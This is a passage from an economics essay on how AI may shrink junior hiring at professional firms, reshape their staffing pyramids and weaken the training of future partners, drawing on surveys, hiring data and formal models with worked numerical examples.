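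Lambert and Schindler report that Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. That evidence stops in late 2024, and average earnings and hours might not show a fall in graduate hiring. A more recent survey by the New York Fed found that over 60 percent of service firms in its region used AI by 2026. They mostly responded by retraining staff, and layoffs were uncommon. Some reduced hiring because of AI, while others hired people to help them use it.

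### The end of the boom

A professional firm's graduate intake is very sensitive to growth and to how many people leave:

intake = number of juniors × (growth rate + share of juniors who leave or move up)

Slower growth and fewer departures and promotions can cut a firm's junior intake by a third, the same drop as KPMG's, even if AI has no effect. Suppose a firm has 5,000 juniors. If it grows by 10 percent a year and 20 percent of its juniors leave or are promoted, it must hire 1,500. If growth slows to 3 percent and only 17 percent leave or are promoted, it must hire 1,000.

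Both changes seem to have happened at the Big Four. PwC's worldwide revenue grew by nearly 12 percent in 2022 and 6 percent in 2023, based on figures in *PwC slashes 200 graduate roles amid UK slowdown*. Its advisory revenue grew by 3 percent in its latest year. Ward-Brennan (2026) says in *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream* that the firms hired too many people during the pandemic boom, then found that staff weren't leaving, because there were few jobs to go to. By July 2026, KPMG and Deloitte were offering redundancy pay above the legal minimum (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Revealed*).

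AI could also be causing some of this. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*, blames both AI and the weak economy for trained graduates moving on more slowly. If other companies hire fewer young accountants because of AI, fewer will leave the Big Four, which will then have fewer places to fill even if their own software has replaced nobody.

### Offshoring and payroll taxes

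Firms can also move junior work to cheaper countries. Accountancy Age's *The Big Four’s new favourite grad is AI* (2025) names offshoring alongside AI as a cause of the British cuts. EY's figures for its latest year also hint at offshoring. Its staff in the Americas fell by 4.9 percent, while its global entities, which include shared teams that work for EY firms around the world, grew by 12.3 percent. EY as a whole grew by about 9,000 people. If AI were replacing juniors on a large scale, the shared teams would probably shrink too, since firms tend to send them standardised work. But the figures don't show how much of the growth was work from the Americas, or how many of the new staff were juniors.

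One of the Big Four executives who predicted that recruitment would halve also blamed higher employment taxes and the minimum wage. In April 2025, the British government raised employers' national insurance, a payroll tax, from 13.8 to 15 percent, and lowered the salary at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000. For a graduate on £35,000, this costs the firm about £930 more a year, which is less than 3 percent of the salary. That might change a close hiring decision, but it is unlikely to explain much of the fall, which began before the tax rose, and it can't explain the cuts in Norway.

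### Hiring for the AI that firms expect

Some executives say firms are hiring cautiously because of productivity gains they expect from AI but have not yet seen. This would help explain why Hosseini and Lichtinger find a decline as early as 2023, when the models were far weaker. A junior hired today may stay for years, and dismissing her later is costly, so a firm that expects AI to do her work soon has a reason not to hire her now. Hosseini and Lichtinger can't test this explanation directly, but they note that junior hiring could recover if firms have overestimated AI.

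*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, November 2026) reports a survey of managers at 1,435 German firms. About 31 percent expected AI to reduce their hiring of entry-level staff over the next two years, 5.5 percent expected it to increase hiring, and 63 percent expected no effect. For experienced staff, 25 percent expected a reduction.

The study also included an experiment in which managers imagined a long-term need for extra capacity on work that entry-level staff usually do. Half of them, chosen at random, considered standardised tasks, such as simple research. The other half considered complex tasks that need judgement, such as preparing recommendations for a particular client. Managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a junior, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks and 0.54 points lower for complex ones. Managers rated human review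 only 0.15 points more important for complex tasks, since they already rated it 4.3 for standardised ones.

If managers do what they said they would, Maister's pharmacies should cut their junior intakes sooner than his brain surgeons. But the experiment measures intentions, and the median firm in it has 38 employees, so it may not predict what Deloitte or McKinsey will do. Ciesil told Lem that consultancies recruit 12 to 18 months before people start work, so graduates who joined in autumn 2026 mostly got their offers in 2025, when the best agents failed most tasks of the kind juniors do. Recruits chosen with the much better models of late 2026 in mind will start in late 2027 or early 2028.

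## Will the pyramid change shape for good?

The pyramid could become permanently narrower, but a few years of low junior hiring wouldn't prove that it had. Senior people eventually leave and somebody has to replace them, so a firm that stops hiring juniors may later need many. How many it needs in the long run depends more on how it trains and promotes people than on how fast they draft.

### Obelisks, diamonds, hourglasses and boxes

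In *AI Is Changing the Structure of Consulting Firms*, Duncan, Anderson and Saviano (2025) propose the obelisk, a tall, narrow firm with fewer layers and smaller teams. Early-career "AI facilitators" build and run the AI workflows, "engagement architects" lead the projects, and "client leaders" manage relationships with executives. They argue that AI now does the work that used to justify thousands of billable junior hours. One example is Unity Advisory, which relies on small groups of senior consultants. Former Big Four partners launched it with $300 million of private capital. Duncan and Anderson run a firm on similar principles, and all three concede that there is no long-term evidence yet.

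A diamond-shaped firm has few juniors, many experienced people in the middle and few partners. *AI may up-end the consulting pyramid* calls this shape the most discussed replacement for the pyramid at mid-sized and large firms, and argues that clients want senior judgement rather than junior analysis. In *Diamonds May Be a Firm's Best Strategy*, Frye (2026) suggests it for accounting firms. In 2025, PwC's chief AI officer, Dan Priest, also predicted a diamond (quoted in Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*).

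The Irish Times reports two more shapes. Some unnamed people in the industry expect an hourglass, because AI will automate routine work in the middle of the firm. On the warehouse project, that work might be the manager's job of handing out tasks and chasing drafts. Antonio Alvarez III, who runs the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal in Europe, prefers a box, with the number of senior staff closer to the number of juniors, because he wants to rely on experienced people instead of large pools of analysts.

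None of these proposals comes with headcounts. The table gives invented ones for a firm of 32 people, the size of Guru Associates.

| Shape | Partners | Managers | Juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid (Guru) | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Obelisk | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Diamond | 5 | 17 | 10 |
| Hourglass | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| Box | 11 | 10 | 11 |

The obelisk and the box are hard to tell apart. *The Pyramid Transformation* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026) lists the obelisk, the diamond and the barbell among the possible shapes for law firms. The barbell is presumably another name for the hourglass.

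There are reasons to be wary of all these predictions. Forrester's *The Future Of AI Consulting Services Is Disruptively Bright* notes that the death of the pyramid has been "pundit fodder for a decade". Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consultancy AlixPartners, told the Financial Times that he expects the pyramid only to "contract a bit", with new junior jobs in managing AI systems. Firms that move up to more senior work will also face competitors there. Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *From up or out to up and out* lists the Big Four, companies' own lawyers and new AI-based firms among them.

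The proposals also include little about where the next generation of senior people will come from. Unity can hire consultants whom the Big Four trained, but if every firm relied on others to train its staff, there would soon be no trained consultants left to hire.

### Replacing the seniors who leave

Friebel and colleagues build a model around this problem. Firms in the model have two layers, juniors and seniors, where "senior" means anyone experienced, not only partners. A senior completes more tasks than a junior. In each period, some juniors learn enough to become seniors, and some people in both layers leave. Firms employ just enough people to finish a fixed number of tasks.

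Let *d*ₕ be the share of seniors who leave each period, *d*ₗ the share of juniors who leave, and *q* the chance that a junior learns enough to qualify. The senior layer stays the same size only if promotions match departures:

juniors × (1 − *d*ₗ) × *q* = seniors × *d*ₕ

Dividing through gives the long-run shape of the firm:

juniors per senior = *d*ₕ ÷ [*q* × (1 − *d*ₗ)]

In one example, 45 percent of seniors and 40 percent of juniors leave each period. A firm with 100 seniors therefore has to find 45 new ones.

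| Chance that a junior qualifies | New seniors from every 100 juniors | Juniors needed to supply 45 seniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 750 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 18 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 57 | 79 | 0.79 |

A two-layer firm is a diamond when it has fewer juniors than seniors, as in the last row. If the chance of qualifying triples from 10 to 30 percent, the firm is still a pyramid. If people keep leaving at the same rate, a firm with five juniors per senior becomes a diamond only when its juniors qualify more than five times as often as before.

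Productivity does not appear in the formula. If AI lets a senior do twice as much work, she is no more likely to leave, so the firm needs the same number of juniors per senior. But it needs fewer people in both layers. Friebel and colleagues get the same ratio when seniors and juniors do different kinds of work and depend on each other.

### A hiring freeze, then a shortage

The ratio can still swing a long way before it settles. In another of their examples, a firm has 41 seniors, who complete 1.4 tasks each, and 43 juniors, who complete one each. AI raises those figures to 2.42 and 1.02. Their equations then give these numbers, rounded to whole people:

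| Period | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 | 1.10 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 | 1.04 |

When AI arrives, the 41 seniors can do 99 of the firm's 100 tasks, so the firm hires nobody and dismisses most of the juniors who haven't yet qualified. By the next period, 17 seniors have left and the firm has almost nobody to promote. The remaining 24 can do only 59 tasks, so the firm needs 40 juniors to do the rest. When many of those juniors qualify, the firm again has slightly too many seniors and makes a smaller cut.

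An observer in period 1 would conclude that AI had abolished the pyramid, but in period 2 it would be steeper than ever. Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter during the freeze a "lost cohort" because they have little chance to work or learn. The next cohort gets plenty of jobs. In the version of the model where seniors and juniors depend on each other, pay partly offsets the gap between the cohorts. The few people hired during a freeze become seniors during a shortage, when firms pay more for them, while those hired in the surge later compete with one another.

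Whether the swings occur depends on how one surplus senior affects the number of future seniors. In this example, 59 percent of seniors stay for another period, so each surplus senior adds an average of 0.59 seniors to the next period. But she also does the work of 2.4 juniors, who would otherwise have produced 0.94 new seniors. One surplus senior now therefore leads to a shortage of 0.35 seniors next period. If AI had instead left seniors only slightly more productive than juniors, the juniors she replaced would have produced 0.42 of a senior, and the surplus would have shrunk without turning into a shortage. In Friebel and colleagues' example of that case, the number of juniors drops from 43 to 30 and then climbs steadily to 36.

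Faster learning can set off the same cycle one period later. Suppose a firm has 11 seniors and 81 juniors, each senior does as much work as 1.8 juniors, and a junior's chance of qualifying for promotion jumps from 10 to 95 percent. The wave of promotions leaves room for only 7 juniors, but one period later the firm needs 42. If each senior did as much work as about 2.7 juniors or more, the swings would never die out.

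The swings in these examples depend on very high turnover. A firm with five juniors per senior that loses only one senior in twenty each year needs just one new senior a year from every hundred juniors. By the same reasoning, a senior would have to do the work of more than 95 juniors before a surplus turned into a shortage, so the formula predicts a smooth change for such a firm.

But juniors in the model also qualify after a single period. At a firm where qualifying takes eight years, nobody may notice the gap left by a hiring freeze until eight years later, when it is too late to train anyone to fill it. That delay could itself cause swings.

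### More work, outside hires and slower learning

The freeze in the example is so severe partly because the firm's workload stays at 100 tasks. If its work had grown by 43 percent, it would have kept all 43 juniors. Alvarez expects AI to increase demand for his firm's services. Friebel and colleagues also consider growing demand, with cheaper work attracting new customers and new firms. If demand grows enough, firms have more work than their seniors can do and immediately hire extra juniors. The freeze then comes later, when those juniors have become seniors, and the long-run ratio doesn't change.

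The model also assumes that every senior was once a junior in the same industry. Consultancies can fill some senior posts with people who learned their trade elsewhere, such as a retailer's logistics manager. Namaan Mian of Management Consulted told the Financial Times that consultancies want more specialised, mid-career staff because it is hard to put a 23-year-old on a project to install AI. In the example where juniors have a 30 percent chance of qualifying, if the firm hires 27 of its 45 new seniors this way, it needs only 100 juniors to supply the other 18. It then has one junior per senior instead of two and a half.

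Law firms have less room to hire experienced people from outside. Most experienced lawyers trained at another law firm, so poaching them just shifts the shortage to that firm. Poached lawyers may also be less useful at first. When Friebel and colleagues assume that seniors do better work at the firm that trained them, firms in their model promote only from within, and a gap in the senior layer lowers a firm's value.

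AI might also slow learning. If the chance of qualifying fell from 30 to 20 percent, the firm would need 3.75 juniors per senior instead of 2.5, even though AI was doing more of the juniors' work. In the studies that Friebel and colleagues cite, AI helped less experienced workers catch up faster in supported settings, but students who had used it freely did worse in exams once they lost access.

For consultancies and law firms, though, the most doubtful assumption is about promotion. In the model, every junior who learns enough and stays becomes a senior. At a real pyramid firm, many capable people leave because there is no room for them. This is easier to see if the same formula is written in terms of careers:

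juniors per senior = years as a junior ÷ (share of juniors promoted × years as a senior)

If juniors stay four years and seniors twenty, a firm like Guru that has stopped growing promotes one junior in twenty-five. If AI halved the number of juniors it needed per project, it could promote two in twenty-five and still replace every senior who left. If it promoted one in five, it could eventually have as many seniors as juniors.

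So productivity can change the shape of a firm that trains more people than it promotes, even if nobody learns faster. The firm would lose some of the profit it makes on juniors' hours and have fewer candidates for partner, but it would not have to return to its old ratio.

Recent job adverts cover too short a period to show whether any fall in junior hiring is temporary or permanent. Friebel and colleagues compared US adverts for people with up to two years' experience with those asking for six years or more. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the ratio of junior to senior adverts fell clearly in technology and finance but changed little in accounting. They describe the result for strategy consulting as mixed.

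### How many juniors can a senior supervise?

A firm also can't have more juniors than its seniors can support. In the earlier example of Garicano's model, a senior could support ten juniors who referred 20 percent of their problems to her. AI can raise or lower the number of juniors each senior can support.

An AI tool that correctly answered half of those questions would double her span. If the ten juniors handle 100 problems a day and AI instead takes over 60 of the easy ones, four juniors can do the other 40. They still refer 20 to the senior, which fills her day, so her span drops to four. The firm has lost six juniors and no seniors, which is roughly what the obelisk's supporters predict.

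Even a tool that answers juniors' questions may at first reduce the span, the number of juniors per senior. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* considers four uses of AI: doing juniors' tasks, helping juniors with their tasks, answering their questions in place of a senior, and helping seniors answer faster. In all four, the span first shrinks and then grows as the AI improves. When AI answers the questions, the span shrinks at first because the firm hires less knowledgeable juniors, who ask more questions, and a senior has to check the AI's answers.

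The drop can be large. With the wages and time requirements from one of the paper's illustrations, and an assumed error rate of 10 percent, juniors can solve 65 percent of problems themselves before AI, and each senior supports 3.6 juniors. The AI becomes worth adopting once it can answer about half of all problems. The firm then hires juniors who can solve only 31 percent themselves, and each senior supports 2.1 of them. That number doesn't return to 3.6 until the AI can answer about 96 percent of problems.

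*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models the whole labour market instead of one firm. In the model, people either do routine work or solve the problems that routine workers can't. An autonomous AI can do both jobs, and its effect depends on how capable it is. If it is about as capable as a routine worker, routine work becomes cheap and demand for problem-solvers rises, so some people move from routine work into problem-solving. If it is as capable as a problem-solver, advice becomes cheap and some of the less expert problem-solvers move into routine work.

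An AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, because they can handle harder problems without competing with it for routine work. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, but more of the benefit goes to the most knowledgeable people.

Spans in this model include AI agents as well as people, so a partner could have a wide span and hardly any human juniors. When AI is as good as a routine worker, the most expert problem-solvers spend their time on problems the AI can't solve, so people still doing routine work have to ask someone less expert for help. Ide and Talamàs also take each person's knowledge as given, which leaves out the years a junior spends learning enough to move up.

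Better AI may not widen spans forever. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, the decisions that still need a person limit the span, to 12.5 juniors per manager in the earlier example. Nobody can cheaply test these decisions in advance. An agent can calculate the cost of fifty versions of a lease overnight, so a manager doesn't have to guess which will be cheapest, but the supermarket chain can't try out closing a warehouse. The paper assumes rather than measures how much time these decisions take, so the limit could be well above any span a real firm would reach.

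It also cites some evidence against the diamond. Ewens and Giroud found that US public companies cut layers of management after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues found that firms investing in AI ended up with a smaller share of mid-level and senior employees. The second result dates from 2023, so it mostly concerns older kinds of AI. Few of these companies are likely to be consultancies or law firms.

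A firm needs enough juniors to replace its seniors and enough seniors to supervise its juniors. In the example where juniors have a 10 percent chance of qualifying, it needs 7.5 juniors per senior. If AI took the easy problems and each senior could supervise only four juniors, a firm with 100 seniors would have 400 juniors, and only 24 of them would become seniors in the time it took 45 seniors to leave. The firm would have to shrink, hire from outside or teach its juniors faster. A Guru that had stopped growing could go from five juniors per senior to four much more easily, by promoting one in twenty instead of one in twenty-five.

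## Who will train the next partners?

Firms train future partners mostly by giving them work that clients pay for. If AI does that work, someone other than the client will have to pay for the training, or firms will do less of it. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) points out that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who built their judgement before AI existed, so the gains may not last once they retire.

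### Why training is slow

*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models a senior who can teach a junior everything she knows as fast as she likes. The junior has no savings and can leave at any time to use what he has learned elsewhere. If she taught him everything at once, he would leave without paying her. So she teaches him slowly and keeps what he produces in the meantime.

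Suppose a fully trained junior produces *y* a year, training lasts *T* years, and both people discount future money at a rate of *r* a year. After *t* years, the junior can leave and produce at his current level for good, or wait another *T* − *t* years and then produce *y* for good. He stays only if

output at time *t* ≤ *y* × exp(−*r*(*T* − *t*))

The senior wants as much output from him as she can get, so she teaches him just enough to make the two sides equal. His output therefore grows at the rate *r*. Because she discounts later years at the same rate, each year of his output is worth *y* × exp(−*rT*) to her at the start, and the whole training period is worth

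*T* × exp(−*rT*) × *y*

A longer training period gives her more years of output, but he produces less in each of them. The total is greatest when *T* = 1/*r*. Putting that into the condition for *t* = 0 gives his starting output, *y*/*e*, or about 37 percent of the trained level. (Garicano and Rayo divide time into separate periods, but their equations lead to the same results.)

If a trained lawyer produces $500,000 a year and the discount rate is 10 percent, the senior does best with ten years of training:

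| Length of training | Junior's output at the start | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $452,000 | $0.45 million |
| 5 years | $303,000 | $1.52 million |
| 10 years | $184,000 | $1.84 million |
| 20 years | $68,000 | $1.35 million |

The junior in the model earns nothing until he finishes training, which isn't true of a McKinsey analyst. But the length of training in the model is realistic. Law firms usually promote associates or let them go after five to nine years, which is how long training would last in the model at a discount rate of 11 to 20 percent.

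Garicano and Rayo also think firms slow training down in practice. Consultancies move associates between industries and kinds of project so that they stay generalists, while most partners are specialists. An associate who became very good at one type of problem could set up on his own. Garicano and Rayo have only anecdotes for law firms, such as accounts of associates who spend years changing the dates on documents.

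### The threshold *e*

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds a machine that can do the simplest work by itself. A junior is no use to the firm until he can outperform the machine, so the senior has to teach him enough to do so for free. In the example, nothing changes if the machine's level, or floor, is below $184,000, because the senior would have taught him that much on the first day anyway.

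If the floor is higher, the junior starts there, and his output still grows at the rate *r*. Let *R* be trained output divided by the floor. For any *R* below *e*, which is about 2.72, he reaches the trained level after

training time = ln(*R*) ÷ *r*

The 2013 paper has the same result for a junior who is already fairly productive before training. Its formula also shows what the shorter training is worth to the senior.

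| AI's floor | *R* | Length of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $184,000 or less | 2.72 or more | 10 years | $1.84 million |
| $250,000 | 2 | 6.9 years | $1.73 million |
| $417,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 years | $0.76 million |

When *R* falls to 2, the senior loses only about 6 percent, and the junior is fully trained three years sooner. In this model that is an improvement, because the extra years were a way to collect payment and taught him nothing more. The danger is that the firm stops hiring juniors when *R* is low. If recruiting a junior and bringing him up to the floor costs $1 million, the firm will still hire him when *R* is 2 but not when *R* is 1.2. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, also sees the greatest risk where onboarding costs are high.

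AI can also make trained people more productive. Suppose the floor is $417,000, but a trained lawyer who uses AI now produces $1 million a year. *R* is then 2.4, training takes 8.8 years, and the senior gains $3.65 million, about twice as much as before AI. So training can still be profitable when *R* is below *e*. In the model, it is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI only when *R* is above *e*. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the floor and the ceiling.

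The definition of *R* has changed between versions of the paper. In what appears to be the earlier one, Garicano and Rayo divide the value of a graduate who uses AI by what AI produces alone. The later version divides a trained graduate's output by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. The two ratios are the same if that novice produces barely more than AI does. But if AI alone produces $300,000, a novice working with it produces $400,000, and a trained lawyer produces $900,000, the older definition gives 3 and the newer one gives 2.25, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

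Both are hard to measure at a real firm, and benchmark scores don't show how much value AI produces alone.

### Same number of jobs, weaker teachers

Ide shows that AI can damage training even if no junior loses a job. In his model, juniors pick up the skill of whichever expert they work for. Suppose six juniors are looking for work and each expert needs three. The two best experts, with skills of 10 and 8, hire all six, so the juniors will have an average skill of 9 when they become experts. AI then takes over some of the routine work, so each expert needs only two juniors. All six still find work, but two now learn from the third-best expert, whose skill is 6. The average falls to 8, and those two will later pass on less skill to their own juniors.

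In the full model, output grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

(juniors per expert)^θ

where θ is between 0 and 1, and is higher if exceptional experts are less rare. Ide illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which AI cuts the juniors per expert from 1.7 to 1.2 and θ is 0.5. Output jumps by 68 percent when firms adopt the AI, because machines are better at the routine work and more experts can now run projects. But growth per generation falls from 30 to 10 percent. After three generations, output is no higher than it would have been without AI, and from then on it is lower.

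The best firms adopt the AI anyway because the juniors they turn away can't pay them to keep hiring juniors instead. A graduate might give up a large part of her future income to learn from a famous partner, but she has no money yet, and no bank will lend against skills it can't seize. She can offer only her labour, which AI has made less valuable. Ide thinks this also helps explain why so many people compete for so few places. McKinsey accepts 0.6 percent of applicants and BCG accepts 1 percent.

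Growth could instead speed up if AI let the best experts run many more projects. A partner who needs 40 percent fewer juniors per project would have to run two thirds more projects to train as many people as before. Ide thinks the evidence so far suggests that the firms using AI most have fewer juniors, but nobody has tracked where the other juniors went. He cites press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The growing intakes at Grant Thornton and Cooper Parry would fit this pattern, though they don't show that partners there are worse teachers.

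There is better evidence that a first job matters for a long time. In a study Ide cites, Oyer found that economists who looked for their first job in a weak market started at lower-ranked universities and published less for years afterwards.

In a 2025 version of his paper, Ide estimated that this kind of automation could lower US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year, which would leave output 1.5 to 10 percent lower after thirty years. The abstract and main results of the June 2026 version don't include those figures, and Ide now calls the overall effect of new technology on the spread of skill theoretically ambiguous, so the old range is best read as a rough guess about one possible outcome rather than his current estimate.

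### What people learn when AI drafts

Ide assumes that a junior who works for a good senior learns from her, and so do Garicano and Rayo. That may no longer be true when AI does the drafting. Shen and Tamkin tested this in 2026 by asking programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some of them with an AI assistant. Those with AI scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without, and didn't finish significantly faster. Some who asked the AI to explain things, instead of just having it write the code, learned about as well as those who worked alone.

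Matt Beane, who studies how people learn skilled work, spent two years observing surgical trainees. In open surgery the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so the trainee takes part. But a surgeon with a robot can do nearly everything herself, so the trainee mostly watches. Only a minority of the trainees he observed became competent with the robot, partly by bending the rules, for instance by operating with less supervision than they should have had.

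He also describes an investment bank that Callen Anthony studied, where partners interpreted an algorithm's valuations and analysts only collected the data. This saved the partners time and kept beginners' mistakes away from clients, but made it harder for the analysts to learn how to value a company.

The same could easily happen on the warehouse project. If an agent can build the cost model overnight, the partner may find it quicker to question the agent herself than to explain the problem to an analyst. The analyst would then never hear why the partner distrusts the pallet figures. McKinsey's *Building expertise in the age of AI* similarly argues that routine work kept beginners in the room where experienced people exercised judgement. Physical distance alone can hinder learning. Emanuel and colleagues, whom Ide cites, found that young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues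 got more feedback and later wrote better code.

There is more opinion than data on how AI affects the training of junior lawyers. Cline (2026), in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer*, argues that lawyers develop expertise by making errors and having a senior lawyer correct them, so they learn less when a tool removes the errors. Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026) describes an industry with about as many junior lawyers as before, who do less of the work that used to teach them. In a 2026 BCG survey, 53 percent of business leaders were worried that junior staff would develop more slowly.

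### The case that AI teaches faster

A lot of junior work teaches very little. An associate who has changed the dates on one set of documents won't learn much from the next fifty. In an extension of Ide's model, automating tasks like that doesn't harm training. If AI frees her to sit in on ten negotiations a year instead of two, she could learn faster than her predecessors.

AI can also pass on what experts know. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant that suggested replies raised the productivity of the least experienced agents by 34 percent. These agents apparently learned from it, because they remained more productive than before even when the system was down. But a support agent finds out within minutes whether an answer worked, while a consultant who gives bad advice about a warehouse may not find out for years, so she needs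 somebody experienced to tell her.

Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, combine the hopeful and gloomy views in one model. People learn at a rate that depends on how many kinds of task they still do:

learning rate = constant × (all tasks − automated tasks)

As AI gets cheaper, firms automate more tasks but also add more new ones. If a firm with ten tasks automates four and adds five, its people do eleven and learn faster. If it automates eight and adds two, they do only four. In the model, firms add more tasks than they automate while the technology is still weak, but this reverses once it is very good.

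The economy can also get stuck in a cycle of declining learning. When people learn little, skilled workers become scarce and expensive, which gives firms a reason to automate more, and people then learn even less. Firms don't take this into account because the skills their staff learn are useful throughout the industry. But once AI is cheap enough, even an ideal planner in this model would let human learning stop. How reassuring that is depends on how much one trusts a model in which skill has no value except in production.

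### Who could pay instead

The hypothetical junior from the earlier section on training costs her firm $200,000 a year in pay and overhead. Before AI, she had earned the firm a net $50,000 by the end of her second year. Suppose AI now does half the work she used to bill for, so she brings in $125,000 in her first year and $175,000 in her second. Her seniors still spend time worth $100,000 teaching her in the first year and $50,000 in the second. The firm therefore loses $175,000 in the first year and $75,000 in the second, or $250,000 in all. Suppose also that $140,000 of her yearly cost is pay, and that from the third year she still earns the firm a profit of $100,000 a year.

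| Remedy | Who pays | What would cover the $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower starting pay | The junior | $125,000 less a year, for two years |
| Longer service | The junior, by passing up better offers | Two and a half more years at the firm |
| Wage subsidy | Taxpayers | 89 percent of her pay, for two years |

Lower pay would leave her with $15,000 a year, so only people with rich parents could take the job. Longer service is more realistic, but the firm needs a way to hold her to it, such as a bonus she must repay if she leaves early. Rayo mentions both longer service at low pay and government grants or loans, but warns that they are costly to the apprentice or to society.

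Loans and grants may also improve learning less than one would hope. In the 2013 model, a senior with no competitors takes a junior's savings as payment for the first lessons and teaches him no faster unless he has a very large sum, more than $1.84 million in the example without AI. A grant could still persuade the firm to hire him. If seniors compete for juniors, even small savings buy faster training.

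Silicon Continent reports that Singapore refunds up to 90 percent of wages when firms provide certified training in judgement, so a wage subsidy of 89 percent is less absurd than it sounds. Ide suggests taxes or limits on some automation tools, along with subsidies for junior jobs that give access to good mentors. The best policy in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* also combines a tax on automation profits with a subsidy. Ide's model suggests that a subsidy that pays the same for every junior job would protect the number of jobs but not the number of juniors who work for the best partners.

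A firm can reduce its training bill by hiring fewer juniors and choosing them better. A Guru that has stopped growing promotes one junior in twenty-five. If it lost $250,000 on each junior, it would spend $6.25 million on training for every new partner. If it promoted one in ten, it would spend $2.5 million. But firms still can't easily tell in advance who will be able to win clients.

Simulated cases are another option. The firm could give a junior the records from an old warehouse project, including those from the depot that counts its pallets twice, and compare her answer with what the team found. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that once AI does the routine work that used to subsidise learning, firms will have to set aside time for this kind of practice. The practice may be cheaper than it sounds. If AI has left the junior short of billable work, her time costs the firm almost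 nothing extra, and an hour a week of feedback from a partner who bills $600 an hour comes to about $30,000 a year. But an exercise can't teach her how to handle an angry depot manager, and it won't make her known to clients.

Juniors can also learn by checking AI drafts, which somebody at the firm has to do anyway. In the earlier memo example, the associate's average time per memo falls from ten hours to 4.5. With a model whose drafts seldom need rewriting, it falls to 2.5, nearly all of it spent checking. That keeps her paid, but someone who has rarely written a memo probably can't tell what is missing from one. She would probably learn more if she sketched her own answer before opening the draft, but that takes longer, and no client will want to pay for the extra time.

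Bloomberg Government's *Legal Mentorship Was Already Broken. AI Just Made It Obvious* argues that law firms should make mentoring "economically legible" by counting it in their accounts. In KM/JD Consulting's example, training paid off because associates then took over some of the partners' work. Training would be less profitable if AI took over that work instead.

Universities could prepare graduates better. Rayo prefers this to grants or longer service, and would have students learn general principles that help them direct AI and judge its output. In his model, this would spare the firm the cost of bringing recruits up to AI's level. But it moves that cost to students and taxpayers, and AI's level keeps rising while the students are still in class.

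### Letting the other firm do it

The cheapest remedy for any one firm is to hire people another firm trained. Firms had less reason to do this before AI, because juniors soon paid for themselves. Suppose two firms each need one trained consultant, who will earn her firm $400,000 in profit over the four years after her training. A firm can train its own consultant, or wait and hire away the other firm's with a $150,000 bonus. The table shows what it gains from each choice.

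| | If the other firm trains | If the other firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, train | $450,000 | $50,000 |
| Before AI, wait | $250,000 | $0 |
| With AI, train | $150,000 | −$250,000 |
| With AI, wait | $250,000 | $0 |

Before AI, a firm does better by training, whatever its rival does. AI makes waiting the better choice, again whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore wait and make nothing, though each would have made $150,000 if both had trained. Matching the rival's bonus doesn't help a firm that trains, because it would cost another $150,000, which is the firm's whole gain.

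Roberts and Wilkins (2026), in *The training crisis*, think the legal profession is already in this position, where everyone who competes for legal work draws on a supply of trained lawyers that the whole profession needs.

The example leaves out some reasons to keep training: some people who leave become clients, and a reputation for training attracts better applicants. The bonus needed to lure a trained person away would also rise as such people became scarce. Once it passed $250,000, a firm would again do better to train its own people if the other firm did the same. But by then the firms might be missing several years' worth of juniors.

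Silicon Continent suggests that competitors could share the cost through an industry-wide training scheme. In the example, it would be enough to require anyone who hires a trained consultant to repay the $250,000 to the firm that trained her. Neither firm would then gain by waiting, so both would train. The rule would have to cover clients, AI companies and start-ups as well as the big firms, because any of them can hire her.
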